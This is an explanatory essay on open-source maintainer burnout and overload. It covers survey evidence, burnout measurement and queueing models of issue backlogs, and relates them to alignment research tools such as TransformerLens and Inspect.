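# Maintainer burnout in open source and its warning for AI safety tools

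## Open-source maintenance, burnout and alignment research tools

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Much of it depends on a few maintainers, often unpaid, who have the authority to accept changes and release new versions and, in practice, the duty to answer anyone who brings them a problem. Anyone else who sends a project code, documentation or a bug report is a contributor. A project will usually carry on when a contributor stops, but a maintainer is harder to replace. In *BurnRiSc* (2026), a proposal for spotting burnout in public activity records, Sanko, Tian and Guizani warn that one departure from a small project can break software that thousands of other systems depend on.

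Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend, has its own open-source tools. Researchers use TransformerLens to look inside language models, and Inspect and Inspect Evals to test what models can and will do. This section covers which of the strains known from open source at large also appear in these tools, and what the evidence is. It distinguishes between a long queue of requests, a shortage of money, a burned-out maintainer and a dead project, because people often confuse them.

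### From bug report to release

Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores each project in a repository alongside discussion of it. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) describes the basic division of labour. Users open issues, which are public messages that report a bug or make a request. Contributors discuss what to do, and maintainers review proposed changes.

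TransformerLens issue 828, listed in the index Ecosyste.ms, is a bug report that logit attribution gave different values for Gemma 2, one of Google's language models. Logit attribution splits a model's output score into the contributions of its internal parts. Any such report goes through roughly the same steps.

Anyone may open an issue. In triage, someone works out whether it describes a real fault, a misunderstanding or a problem that somebody has already reported, and how urgent it is. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, a person needs at least the "triage" role to label an issue, mark it as a duplicate or close one that someone else opened. Before GitHub added that role in 2019, a maintainer who wanted help with triage had to give the helper permission to change the code as well. Issues that nobody has dealt with yet form the backlog.

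Diagnosing a bug takes skill and time but no permission. Someone has to reproduce it and find out whether the cause is in TransformerLens, the user's own script, or the outside software that supplies the model. Bryce Meyer, who became the project's primary maintainer in April 2024, split its tests into two groups partly to make this search easier. Meyer explains in *TransformerLens 2.0* that if the tests of the library's isolated logic pass but the tests that involve outside resources fail, the person debugging can rule out a large part of the code.

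Anyone may also write the fix. A contributor copies the repository, changes the code and submits the proposed change, called a pull request, which a maintainer must review before accepting or rejecting it.

Anyone can comment on a GitHub pull request as a reviewer, but where a project requires an approving review, only someone with write access can give it. Write access is also needed to merge the change and to publish a release. The reviewer has to judge whether the fix is right and whether it will break the work of people who relied on the old behaviour.

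Researchers install TransformerLens as a package, so a merged bug fix does not reach them until a maintainer releases a new version. Under the rules Meyer introduced, ordinary changes collect in a development copy of the code until there are enough to justify a release. When a fix addresses a bug in the current version, maintainers release it immediately. For these releases, only the last part of the version number changes, so users know they can upgrade without changing their own code.

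Contributors can therefore take over much of the finding and fixing, but each fix still has to wait for someone with write access. Answering users needs no permission, but it tends to fall to the maintainers anyway. GitHub acknowledged in 2019 that keeping up with feedback and decisions in a growing project can amount to a full-time job on top of a maintainer's existing work.

A project can also make it harder for users to move from reporting faults to fixing them. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the November 2026 release of Inspect Evals, limits pull requests to contributors whom the project has approved in advance. Others can no longer submit fixes. They open an issue and upload the logs of the failed run, and the maintainers look for the cause. Generality Labs does not give its reason for the rule there.

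### What burnout means and how researchers measure it

The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome "resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The organization does not classify burnout as a medical condition, and it uses the term only for experiences at work.

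That last restriction is awkward for open source, where many maintainers have no employer for the work they do. The history of the term supports counting them. Freudenberger, the psychologist who coined "burnout" in 1974, had been observing volunteers at aid organizations, according to *Job Demands–Resources Theory* (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, 2023).

Researchers measure burnout with questionnaires, most often the Maslach Burnout Inventory of 1981. Its three scales were emotional exhaustion, depersonalization and reduced personal accomplishment. Depersonalization meant a cold, detached attitude towards the people one serves, which fits a nurse better than a programmer. In the 1990s Schaufeli and colleagues replaced it with cynicism, a distant attitude towards the work in general. A maintainer who scored high on all three would feel drained, no longer care about the project and believe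 that none of their work on it was any good.

The main alternative, the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, has eight statements on exhaustion and eight on disengagement. The National Academy of Medicine's *Measuring Job and Academic Burnout with the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory (OLBI)* quotes one of the exhaustion statements: "There are days when I feel tired before I arrive at work". The exhaustion scale covers physical and mental tiredness as well as emotional tiredness. One of the disengagement statements is about speaking negatively about one's work more and more often.

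The Oldenburg inventory leaves out accomplishment, for reasons that Sinval, Queirós and colleagues review in *Transcultural Adaptation of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory (OLBI) for Brazil and Portugal* (2019). Reduced accomplishment has weaker links to the causes and effects of burnout than the other two dimensions, and it seems to develop separately from them. Some researchers think it is a consequence of burnout or a personality trait. The Oldenburg inventory is also free, while the Maslach inventory is a commercial product.

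Neither questionnaire gives a diagnosis. Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld (2024), in *Burnout*, quote an earlier publication's statement that no clinical research has tied any particular score on the Maslach inventory to serious problems in well-being or performance. They conclude that nobody can measure how common burnout is, and they doubt that it is a single condition, partly because it is hard to distinguish from depression. Bakker and colleagues find the concept useful but also report the overlap, citing a correlation of 0.80 between burnout and depression across studies. A worn-out maintainer's exhaustion is still real, but a headline percentage of "burned-out" maintainers depends on the cutoff someone chose, and a farewell post that mentions burnout deserves weight as a self-description.

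### Demands and resources

Job demands-resources theory is the usual explanation for burnout. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained physical, mental or emotional effort. Resources are the parts that help a person do the work, cope with the demands or grow. Roughly, people burn out when demands stay above resources. For a maintainer, demands might include forty unread issues and a furious user, while resources might include a second maintainer, paid hours and the freedom to say no.

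*The job demands-resources model of burnout* (2001) studied 374 workers in human services, industry and transport. It found that high demands were associated mainly with exhaustion, and a lack of resources mainly with disengagement. On this account, a maintainer who gets a modest number of requests but no help, no thanks and no say could disengage without being overworked. Resources also act as a buffer, so the same workload does less harm to someone with support. Bakker and colleagues also describe a loop in which people under strain concentrate badly, make mistakes and communicate poorly, which creates more work and more strain. For example, a tired reviewer might merge a faulty fix, which then leads to new issues.

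Sanko and colleagues call open source close to a worst case for the theory because people can make unlimited requests without paying, no manager can reassign the work, and no organization is in a position to notice a maintainer's decline. The way projects are set up is therefore a reason to expect burnout, but it doesn't establish how much burnout there is.

The causal link from job stressors to burnout is also weaker than it sounds. Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle, in *Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout*, pooled 48 studies that followed 26,319 people over time. Stressors led to slightly more burnout, and burnout led to a larger increase in later stressors. Mainz University's *Award for meta-analysis on the relationship between job stressors and burnout* (2022) describes the effect of burnout on stressors as a change in how people perceive them. Few of the studies measured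 stressors objectively, so it is hard to tell how much the load grew and how much it came to feel heavier. Bakker and colleagues cite an earlier review in which the best-supported findings were that control and support at work went with less exhaustion. The evidence on workload was weaker.

The number of open issues in an open-source project is, by itself, a poor sign of maintainer burnout. Whether the maintainer has help and can refuse requests may matter more. A burned-out maintainer's account of impossible users is good evidence of how the work feels to that person, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the users did, which is better judged from their messages.

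### Overload, burnout, quitting and abandonment

Overload, burnout, quitting and abandonment can each occur without the others, though sometimes too many requests exhaust a maintainer, who leaves, and the project dies. Overload is a mismatch between the work that arrives and the people available to do it. Burnout is a state that one of those people may be in, and quitting is that person's act of leaving. A project is abandoned when nobody reviews changes, answers users or releases new versions any more.

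In the spring of 2024, TransformerLens had plenty of work left but no visible burnout. Meyer had just spent a month on it part-time. He and the contributors had dealt with every waiting pull request and merged about 30, but he wrote in a release announcement that the issue tracker was "still full of items". He also wrote that he was happy with the progress and hoped to go full-time. The announcement contains no evidence of burnout, but it is weak evidence about his state of mind, since most people wouldn't admit to exhaustion in one.

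Conversely, the theory would predict burnout in a maintainer who has a manageable queue but faces a few hostile users alone. A burned-out person doesn't necessarily leave or even sound unhappy. Sanko and colleagues point out that someone can be exhausted and disengaged while writing civil comments.

People also quit for a new job, a new baby or a new interest. In their study, Sanko and colleagues separated ten contributors who had publicly disclosed burnout from twelve whose activity had collapsed by a comparable amount without such a disclosure. A contributor whose recorded activity suddenly stops could belong to either group.

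A project can continue after its maintainers leave. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, had not been involved for some time when Meyer was running it. Meyer then needed to step back, and Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. Two months later, Larson announced the project's biggest release yet in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026). Larson does not explain why Meyer stepped back, so the announcement is evidence of a successful handover but not evidence for or against burnout. The harm from a departure depends largely on the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. If that number is one, a single resignation may stop the project. A project can also be abandoned without a resignation, if an employer cancels it while its staff stay on or a maintainer keeps the title but stops replying.

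A funding gap can add to the strain on a maintainer, but a grant application is evidence only of a need for money. TransformerLens and Inspect Evals have both sought bridge funding, a short grant to keep work going between two longer sources of income, but neither request shows that anyone had burned out.

### The tools and what depends on them

An alignment research tool is shared software that researchers use to study, test or steer AI models for safety. TransformerLens is a library for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a trained model has learned. Researchers can load any of more than 9,000 open models and record, change or remove activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it runs. Nanda wrote the library after leaving the AI company Anthropic, out of frustration with the tools available to independent researchers. On the funding site Manifund,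 a supporter of the project counted more than 500 public repositories that relied on it, including some from Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, three AI safety organizations.

Inspect is a framework for evaluations, standard tests of what an AI model can or will do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made it open source in May 2024. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

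Inspect Evals is a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the motive was to stop organizations from each writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. Arcadia Impact, which ran the collection before Generality Labs, called it the largest central repository of open-source evaluations as of September 2025, when it held more than 90. Arcadia Impact argued that without it, people would have to run unmaintained research code from separate repositories.

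If one of these tools crashes, a researcher loses an afternoon, but a plausible wrong number does more harm because it can end up in a finding about whether a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset of questions with expected answers, solvers that put the questions to the model, and a scorer that grades the replies. An error in any of them changes the result. The institute lists a fix for long replies from Google's Gemini models, which had been stopping at an output limit. In a test of whether a model could plan a cyberattack, a reply cut off halfway could count as a failure and make the model look safer than it was. Another fix concerns approval policies, the rules that decide which of an AI agent's actions may go ahead. The policies now check an action under the tool it actually runs, whatever name the agent gave it. Both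 fixes are one-line entries that mention no published result altered by either fault.

Until version 3.0, supporting a new family of models in TransformerLens, an interpretability library, meant reimplementing its architecture inside the library. Larson calls any divergence from the original "a latent source of bugs", and a researcher who studied a faulty copy could describe a mechanism that the real model does not have. Version 3.0 wraps the original model instead. It also no longer adjusts the model's weights by default when loading them, so an old experiment may produce different internal values unless the researcher switches on a compatibility mode. This change was deliberate and Larson documented it, but it still created work, including writing the migration guide and answering users who missed it.

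Most public information about maintainers comes from release announcements, issue trackers, contribution rules and grant applications. These can establish a backlog, a change of maintainer or a shortage of money, but evidence of burnout has to come from maintainers' own accounts or their answers to a questionnaire.

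## How many maintainers quit, and the reasons they give

More than half of the maintainers in the best-known surveys have quit a project or considered quitting one. In one of those surveys, about a quarter of all respondents gave burnout as a reason. People who had already left mostly told researchers that they had taken a new job, changed roles or lost interest. Part of this difference in reasons may be real, but much of it comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

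### The Tidelift surveys

Tidelift pays open-source maintainers and sells businesses help with securing and maintaining the software they rely on. It surveyed maintainers in early 2021, in November and December 2022, and in mid-2024. Nearly 400 people answered the first survey, and 59% of them had quit or considered quitting, according to Grams's *More than half of maintainers have quit or considered quitting* (2021). The share was 58% in the second survey and 60% in the third, according to Grams's later post *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless*. The third survey had 437 respondents, 45% of whom had been maintainers for more than ten years, according to *Opinionated summary of Tidelift State of Open Source Maintainer report*, a post on an Indian open-source forum.

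Most of the detailed figures come from the second wave. Tidelift (2023) recruited people through its own email lists and social media, and kept the answers of 339 respondents who maintained at least one project and had completed most of the questionnaire. When asked "Have you quit or considered quitting maintaining a project?", 22% said they had quit, 36% said they had considered it and 43% said they had done neither.

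That question has no time limit and is about leaving "a project", while 84% of the respondents maintained at least two and a fifth maintained more than ten. Someone who dropped a weekend experiment in 2012 and now happily runs three other projects would count as having quit. In the 2021 wave, more than two thirds of those with over ten projects had quit or considered quitting one. Grams presents this as a sign of strain, and it may be, but people with more projects also have more chances to quit one.

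The screening rule matters even more because it limited the sample to people who still maintained something. The 22% are people who left one project and either stayed in open source or came back to it. Those who left open source for good are missing, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many maintainers leave, and it isn't obvious whether the true number would be higher or lower.

"Considered quitting" is weaker still, because it counts a passing thought after a bad week the same as a drafted resignation. Grams wrote in 2021 that only a quarter of the 59% had quit, or about 15% of the sample. (In the 2023 report, no answer moved by more than four points between the waves, which implies at least 18%, so "a quarter" was probably a loose figure.) Of those who had thought about quitting and stayed, some felt a duty to their users, and one had found good co-maintainers. Others took a break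 or lowered their standards. One, who may well have been burned out, was doing the bare minimum "until I either give up completely or find my mojo again".

Tidelift then asked only those who had quit or considered quitting for the "key reasons", and let them choose as many as applied. The percentages that people usually quote are therefore shares of that group. The last column below converts them into shares of all respondents.

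| Reason for quitting or considering it | Share of those asked, early 2021 | Share of those asked, late 2022 | Share of all respondents, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other things in life and work took priority | 60% | 54% | 31% |
| Lost interest | 45% | 51% | 30% |
| Burnout | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| Not enough pay to make it worthwhile | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Took too much time | 44% | 36% | 21% |
| Did not enjoy maintenance work | 31% | 34% | 20% |
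| Overwhelmed by users' demands | 28% | 27% | 16% |

About 58% of the people who answered the quitting question had quit or considered it, and 44% of those ticked burnout, which is about 26% of everyone who answered (0.44 × 0.58 = 0.255). The report's chart for the quitting question gives 349 answers for the second wave and 265 for the first, while its chart of reasons reverses the two numbers. The second wave had only 339 respondents, so 265 must be the number who answered the quitting question in late 2022. About 153 of them had quit or considered it, and only about 67 of those ticked burnout.

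Tidelift did not publish separate reasons for the roughly 58 people who had quit and the roughly 95 who had only considered it. The figures would be the same whether all of the quitters had burned out or none had. So the survey doesn't support the claim that 44% of maintainers quit because of burnout, and the corrected figure of 26% doesn't measure how many did either.

Burnout's fall from 50% to 44% between the waves probably doesn't mean much. About 200 people answered in the first wave and 150 in the second, so chance alone could easily produce a six-point difference. Changing the answer options can also shift results by more than six points. A separate question asked what maintainers disliked about the role. In 2022 Tidelift removed the option of feeling underappreciated, and the share choosing personal stress rose from 45% to 54%. In 2024 the share fell to 43%, which Grams attributes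 to the company restoring the option.

Respondents ticked a box for burnout and decided for themselves what the word meant. None of them completed the Maslach or Oldenburg burnout inventory. In 2021, 64% of those who named personal stress as one of the things they most disliked about maintaining also cited burnout, a higher share than among respondents overall. Grams reads this as a clue to what causes burnout, but respondents may have been using two names for the same experience.

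Tidelift has a commercial interest in the answers. It sells the upkeep that unpaid volunteers might stop doing, and its mailing lists probably include many maintainers it pays. When Tidelift (2024) announced the third survey to the press, it led with the finding that paid maintainers do much more security work. Its interest is easier to see in its choice of headlines than in the numbers. The 2023 report, for instance, introduces pay as the obvious way to stop people from quitting, but it also shows that more people wanted help from another experienced maintainer (64%, counting two versions of that answer) than wanted more income (56%).

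### "60% unpaid, 60% quitting, 44% burnout"

These three figures come from Tidelift and are often cited together. The blog post *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* lists them in one sentence while discussing a report by the psychologist Miranda Heath, so a reader would naturally take them for Heath's findings.

The 44% comes from the late-2022 survey, and the 60% who are unpaid appear in both the late-2022 and 2024 surveys. The 60% who have quit or considered quitting is either the 2024 result, in which case the three figures mix surveys taken about a year and a half apart, or the 2022 result of 58%, rounded up.

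A bigger problem is that the first two figures are shares of everyone who answered, while the third is a share of the people counted in the second. As shares of everyone who answered, the late-2022 figures are 60%, 58% and 26%. The 60% also overstates how many maintainers were unpaid. That many described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, but only 46% reported receiving no pay for maintenance. Tidelift explains that a fifth of the self-described hobbyists earned some income from it, probably too little to make them feel semi-professional.

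The wording of these findings has changed as people repeated them. Ramaswami (2023), in *Open source maintainers*, an article for the Linux Foundation, wrote that 59% "have considered quitting", but that figure also included maintainers who had quit. Heath, in *Burnout in open source*, a 2026 talk at the FOSDEM conference, described the 60% from 2024 as developers who had considered quitting open source, which is a much bigger step than giving up one project.

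Survey dates also get lost. The software company Sonar published the late-2022 results in an undated post, *Maintainer burnout is real*, which still refers to "this year's survey". Grams's copy of the same text gives the survey date in its first sentence. Anyone who finds only Sonar's version in 2026 could easily mistake four-year-old answers for new ones.

### Heath's study of burned-out developers

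Heath's 2025 report asks why open-source developers burn out, where Tidelift had mainly counted those who thought of leaving. It has three parts. She reviewed the academic literature, interviewed developers, and sorted the recurring themes in blog posts, podcasts, videos and online discussions by people working in and around open source. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* counts 57 of these community pieces and seven interviewees. (In her FOSDEM talk Heath mentions eight.)

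She identified six factors. Two are difficulty getting paid and toxic behaviour in the community. A third is workload, which often comes on top of a paid job. The fourth is that people who took up programming to create things find maintenance unrewarding, because it involves more repetition and more people management. She calls the fifth hyper-responsibility, the feeling that nobody else would keep the project going, which makes it hard to refuse requests or slow down. The last is pressure to prove oneself to employers and peers, which some developers blamed partly on GitHub's badges and public contribution counts.

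Several of these fit the demands-resources account of burnout, but hyper-responsibility also gives burned-out people a reason to stay, like the maintainers in Tidelift's first survey who kept going out of duty. If it is common, the number of maintainers who quit will understate the number who are burned out.

The study can't show how common any of this is, because Heath drew her cases from writing about burnout. Unpaid maintainers who get too many requests but feel fine are unlikely to write or record a podcast about it. Without them for comparison, it is hard to know whether the six factors distinguish burned-out maintainers from the rest or are just ordinary conditions of open-source work. The interviews help a little, since they included some developers who had avoided burnout, but seven or eight people are too few to settle the question. Heath also acknowledges that most of the material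 came from white men and that other groups probably face pressures she missed.

Heath relies on other people's surveys to estimate the scale of the problem. One is Tidelift's, and the other found that 73% of 26,348 developers had experienced burnout at some point in their careers. According to *Opinionated summary of the report on Burnout in Open Source Software Communities*, the second survey covered closed-source as well as open-source developers, so many of them may have burned out in ordinary jobs. At FOSDEM, Heath asked who in the audience had experienced burnout while working in open source, and judged that an even larger share raised their hands. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about burnout, so they may have been more likely than other developers to have experienced it.

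The software company Sentry paid for the research through the Open Source Pledge, its scheme for getting companies to fund maintainers. Members promise at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Heath's first recommendation is to pay developers, which is what the Pledge exists to promote, so there is reason to look closely at how much weight she gives to pay. But in her article for the Pledge, *Burnout in Open Source*, she also warns that the wrong kind of payment could make burnout worse by giving funders control over a maintainer's work.

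For a talk in October 2026, Heath (2026) listed five factors, dropping the pressure to prove oneself from the earlier list. The categories are one researcher's way of sorting what people wrote, and another researcher might reasonably sort it differently. Heath also announced a follow-up study on how AI coding affects burnout.

### People who had already left

In *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (2019), Miller, Widder and colleagues searched GitHub's records for people who had made at least 100 commits, or saved changes to code, in each of three consecutive half-years and then no more than five in the next. (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software.) They found 702 who had stopped within the past year and had public email addresses, and asked each of them a single open question about why they had reduced their contributions. The researchers offered no list of answers, to avoid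 suggesting reasons.

The 151 people who replied gave 239 reasons, which the researchers sorted into groups. The most common reason was a new job that did not support open-source work, with 37 mentions. A changed role or project had 25, lost interest had 24, and lack of time for personal reasons had 23. People in that last group often mentioned getting married or having children. Sixteen people mentioned a lack of support from peers, and there was no group for burnout.

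Occupational reasons, including leaving university, came up 106 times in total. They also dominated among people who spent a larger share of their time than average on support work (handling issues and pull requests). Of these people, 67% gave at least one occupational reason, compared with 72% of the others.

Miller and colleagues warn that some respondents may have given a socially acceptable reason for leaving instead of the real one, and a new job is a very acceptable reason. So they also looked up public CVs for 103 of the people who had left and 103 similar contributors who had stayed active. They fitted a survival model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the risk of leaving. Starting or ending a job or a course of study within the past year multiplied the risk by about 2.5, which supports what people said about their jobs.

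In the same model, people who did an above-average amount of support work had 1.43 times the risk of leaving, but the result was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a plausible range from about 0.8, a slightly lower risk, to about 2.4, nearly as strong as the effect of changing jobs. With only 206 people, the study could neither show that dealing with users drives people away nor rule it out.

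Miller and colleagues' selection method probably made them less likely to find burnout. They looked for people who went from heavy activity to almost none within six months, and they note that people who leave gradually may have other reasons. A maintainer who wears down over two years, reviewing a little less each month, would not have met their criteria. They also selected people by code changes without checking whether they had a maintainer's duties, so many of the 702 may never have had to answer users.

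Contributors who suddenly stop haven't always quit. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021), a study of core developers on GitHub, distinguishes disengagement from short breaks and periods when people do only non-coding work. Twelve of the people who replied to Miller and colleagues had moved their work to private repositories, and ten had changed platforms.

Still, Tidelift's respondents and these leavers agree more than the headlines suggest. The top answer in both Tidelift waves in the table was that other things in life and work took priority. Ramaswami reports that a 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers also found that contributors often leave because of other personal or professional commitments.

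### Projects that failed

For *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) started with the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub and selected 542 that had received no commits for a year and 76 whose documentation declared them abandoned. They emailed 414 developers to ask why the projects had stopped and got 118 replies. For another 36 projects, they took the reason from the README, the project's introductory file. After they excluded projects that the developers considered finished or planned to revive, 104 failed projects remained.

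The most common cause was a stronger competitor, which accounted for 27 projects. In twelve of these cases, Google or Apple had released its own version of what the project did. Another 20 projects were obsolete, and 14 were built on outdated technology. The main contributor's lack of time and lack of interest accounted for 18 projects each. Burnout was not a category here either, and just one developer blamed high demand from users, who mostly raised trivial issues.

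Many of these projects seem to have ended for good reasons, so counting abandoned projects is a bad way to count burned-out maintainers. If Google now maintains an equivalent tool, maintaining a volunteer's version may waste everyone's time. Another 17 developers considered their projects complete, and one compared his to a finished building.

The categories also obscure some of the strain on maintainers. One developer wrote that he was the only maintainer, with many feature requests and not enough time. Coelho and Valente quote this under lack of time, although it could also be called overload. Their lack-of-interest group puts people who got bored together with people who had changed jobs, and even includes one who was no longer working on the project because the company that owned it had fired him.

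Coelho and Valente also counted the issues left open in the failed projects. The median was 43 for projects that failed for reasons related to the developers, 21 for reasons related to the project itself and 12 for outside reasons, such as a competitor. These differences were not statistically significant, though they look like what overload would produce. A long backlog could also be a result of the maintainer's departure, because issues keep piling up after a maintainer stops answering.

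### How the choice of cases changes the reasons

Gray (2022), in *To Disengage or Not to Disengage*, searched the web and podcast descriptions for words such as "farewell" and "goodbye" to find people who had publicly announced their departure. His preliminary results cover 41 cases. Hostility in the community was the most common reason (13 people), followed by lack of support (12), disagreement with the project's direction (11), lack of time (8) and burnout (7). Those who mentioned burnout usually gave another reason too.

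Gray points out that hostility did not appear in the results of Miller and colleagues, and he suspects the difference comes from how each study defined and found its leavers. This seems right. Someone who drifts away after starting a new job has little to announce, while someone who leaves after a year of insults has more to say and perhaps a grievance, so farewell posts will overstate how common dramatic reasons are. Private replies to a stranger's email may understate it, since it is easiest to say one got busy.

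How often burnout appears also depends on how each study looked for it. It came up in nearly all of Heath's community material because she had looked for it, in 44% of answers when Tidelift listed it as an option, and in 7 of Gray's 41 farewells. In the open answers that Miller and colleagues collected, it was not a separate category. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake.

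Burnout and lost interest overlap as reasons for quitting. The World Health Organization's definition of burnout includes mental distance from one's job, so a burned-out maintainer could truthfully report a loss of interest, as could one who had simply found a more exciting project. One developer told Coelho and Valente, "My interest began to wane; I moved to other projects", which fits either case. Tidelift let people tick both burnout and lost interest but did not publish how many did. A job change can also hide burnout, if an exhausted maintainer takes the new job partly to get away. But some people who were merely bored may have ticked burnout because it is a more sympathetic explanation.

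To find out how many maintainers leave because of burnout, researchers would have to give an established questionnaire to a representative sample of active maintainers and check a year or two later who had left. None of these studies did that. Until one does, it is reasonable to believe that burnout is a factor for a substantial minority of those who consider leaving, and that changes in work and life account for more of the departures than burnout does.

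Job changes may explain an even larger share of departures from research software, because much of it depends on people in temporary positions. *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024) surveyed former contributors to Astropy, a library for astronomers. Of the 80 who took part, 53 had stopped because their work had changed, for example because they had graduated, switched careers or left academia. Another 16 were still willing to contribute, but the software already did what they needed.

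## Why requests outgrow the people who answer them

Software is easy to copy, so an open-source library can gain any number of users without extra work from anyone. But answering a question about it still takes a person's time. If one user in a hundred asks for help each month, a library that grows from 1,000 users to 100,000 goes from 10 requests a month to 1,000, while its maintainer has no more free time than before.

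Companies that sell software also get more questions as they grow, but each new customer brings in money to pay for the answers. *Nip it in the Bud* (Hsieh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the paid support teams of commercial vendors with the small groups of volunteers who help open-source users.

### Attention as the scarce resource

The researcher Nadia Eghbal (now Nadia Asparouhova) made the best-known version of this argument in *Working in Public* (2020). She argues that finished code is a public good, because anyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Producing code is different, because every request uses up some of the maintainers' attention. A reader's summary, *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020), quotes her: "Maintainers can't stop users from bidding for their attention". In *Making is Show Business now*, Danco (2020) calls this an upside-down tragedy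 of the commons, since users can wear out the code's creators but not the code itself.

On this account, a million people who use a library without contacting its maintainer take up very little of the maintainer's time, while a hundred who each ask a weekly question that takes half an hour to answer would take up 50 hours a week. Code contributions also take up maintainers' attention. Eghbal calls a contribution extractive if maintainers must put more effort into evaluating it than it is likely to be worth.

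Eghbal also sorts projects by how fast their users and contributors are growing. In *Learning from Open Source Communities*, a podcast interview (Chokshi and Eghbal, 2022), she discusses the type she calls a stadium, in which one or two developers serve a large audience. Linux also has a huge audience, but it has enough contributors to share the work. Astropy, the astronomers' library, has many contributors for its modest number of users. Eghbal thinks GitHub helped create the stadiums by making projects easy to find and giving them all the same buttons for making requests and contributing. She compares the result to a small town after someone builds a highway to it.

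Her earlier article *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (Increment, 2019) gives the example of Godot, a game engine. Its users opened 9,471 issues in 2018, about 182 a week, and the project claimed two core developers. Long lists of contributors can hide this kind of imbalance. Fastlane, a tool for app developers, listed over 900 contributors, but four people made more than 70% of its commits in 2018.

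The article also cites a 2015 study in which nearly two thirds of popular GitHub projects had only one or two maintainers. Having so few maintainers doesn't by itself make a project a stadium, because a small, finished library may need only one, and Eghbal acknowledges that such projects may simply involve less work. Whether a project has too few maintainers depends on how much work arrives.

Her main recommendation is that projects can be public without letting everyone participate. Whatever its motive, the Inspect Evals rule limiting pull requests to approved contributors has this effect. Anyone may run the evaluations, but fewer people can send the maintainers code to review. Scattered Thoughts' *Working in public* (2021), a review of the book, concludes that developers could give the code away and charge for their time, as those behind the database SQLite do.

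### The arithmetic of a backlog

Let λ be the number of items (issues, pull requests and questions) that arrive each week, h the average hours each one takes, and C the hours a week the maintainers have for them. The load is λh/C. The maintainers can keep up while the load is below 1, but not once it exceeds 1, however well they organize the work.

For example, if a project gets 40 requests a week and each takes half an hour, they need 20 hours of work. If the only maintainer has 10 hours, the load is 2. The maintainer handles 20 requests a week and the other 20 join the backlog, which reaches 1,040 after a year. Triage changes which requests wait, but it takes time and reduces the total only if some are rejected. To keep up, the maintainer would have to find another 10 hours a week, cut the average time per request to 15 minutes, or turn away half the requests.

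Eghbal doesn't say how long Godot's two developers spent on each issue, so we can't tell from the issue count alone whether they were overloaded. At half an hour each, the 182 weekly issues would have taken 91 hours, more than the 80 hours that two people have in a 40-hour week, before either of them wrote any code. At ten minutes each, they would have taken about 30 hours.

Delays get worse well before the load reaches 1. The maintainer can finish μ = C/h items a week, or 20 in the example. In the simplest queueing model, an item takes 1/(μ − λ) weeks on average from arrival to completion.

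| Items arriving per week | Load | Average time to completion | Average number of unfinished items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.1 weeks (17 hours) | 1 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.2 weeks (34 hours) | 3 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.5 weeks (3.5 days) | 9 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1 week | 19 |
| 20 or more | 1 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 10 arrivals a week to 18 adds 80% to the work but makes the wait five times as long, because requests come in clumps. Ten bug reports may arrive together the day after a release, and a maintainer can't use time left over from a quiet day to answer them. At a load of 0.5 there is room for ten extra items a week, so a clump soon clears. At 0.9 there is room for only two, and the next clump often arrives before the last one has cleared. A project can therefore gain users for years with no visible trouble and then become slow within a few months.

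The last column of the table is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time to completion, which equals the average backlog under Little's law. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) tested this on real project records, including 1,672 resolved issues from Apache, a family of open-source projects. Across projects and periods, the correlation between this product and the actual backlog was 0.73 to 0.83. That is decent support for treating an issue tracker as a queue, but it doesn't validate the table's other assumptions.

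### Where real projects depart from the model

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that one maintainer handles them one at a time. It also assumes that many requests are quick to handle and a few take long, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the maintainer eventually deals with every request.

Delays are longer when job sizes vary more than the simple formula assumes, and they may, since one issue needs a link to the manual and another needs a week of debugging. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), a study of the Linux kernel, uses a more general formula that multiplies the time in line by (1 + CV²)/2, where CV is the standard deviation of job size divided by the mean. In the simple model CV is 1, so the multiplier is 1. If CV were 3, the multiplier would be 5, and at 18 arrivals a week the average time to completion would rise from half a week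 to about 2.3 weeks. According to the study, some fixes also lead to follow-up work months later, so finished jobs can add new ones to the queue.

Requests may also bunch together more than chance would suggest. *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery* (2011) modelled a team handling service requests for a software product and found that a simple model grossly underestimated the waits because of this bunching. In a more realistic model, eight people were busy 98% of the time and requests waited 26.3 working days. Ten people cut the total time to 2.9 days, and twelve cut it only to 2.2. A part-time helper could therefore make a big difference to users when a maintainer is just about keeping up, but would barely be noticeable in a project with a load of 2.

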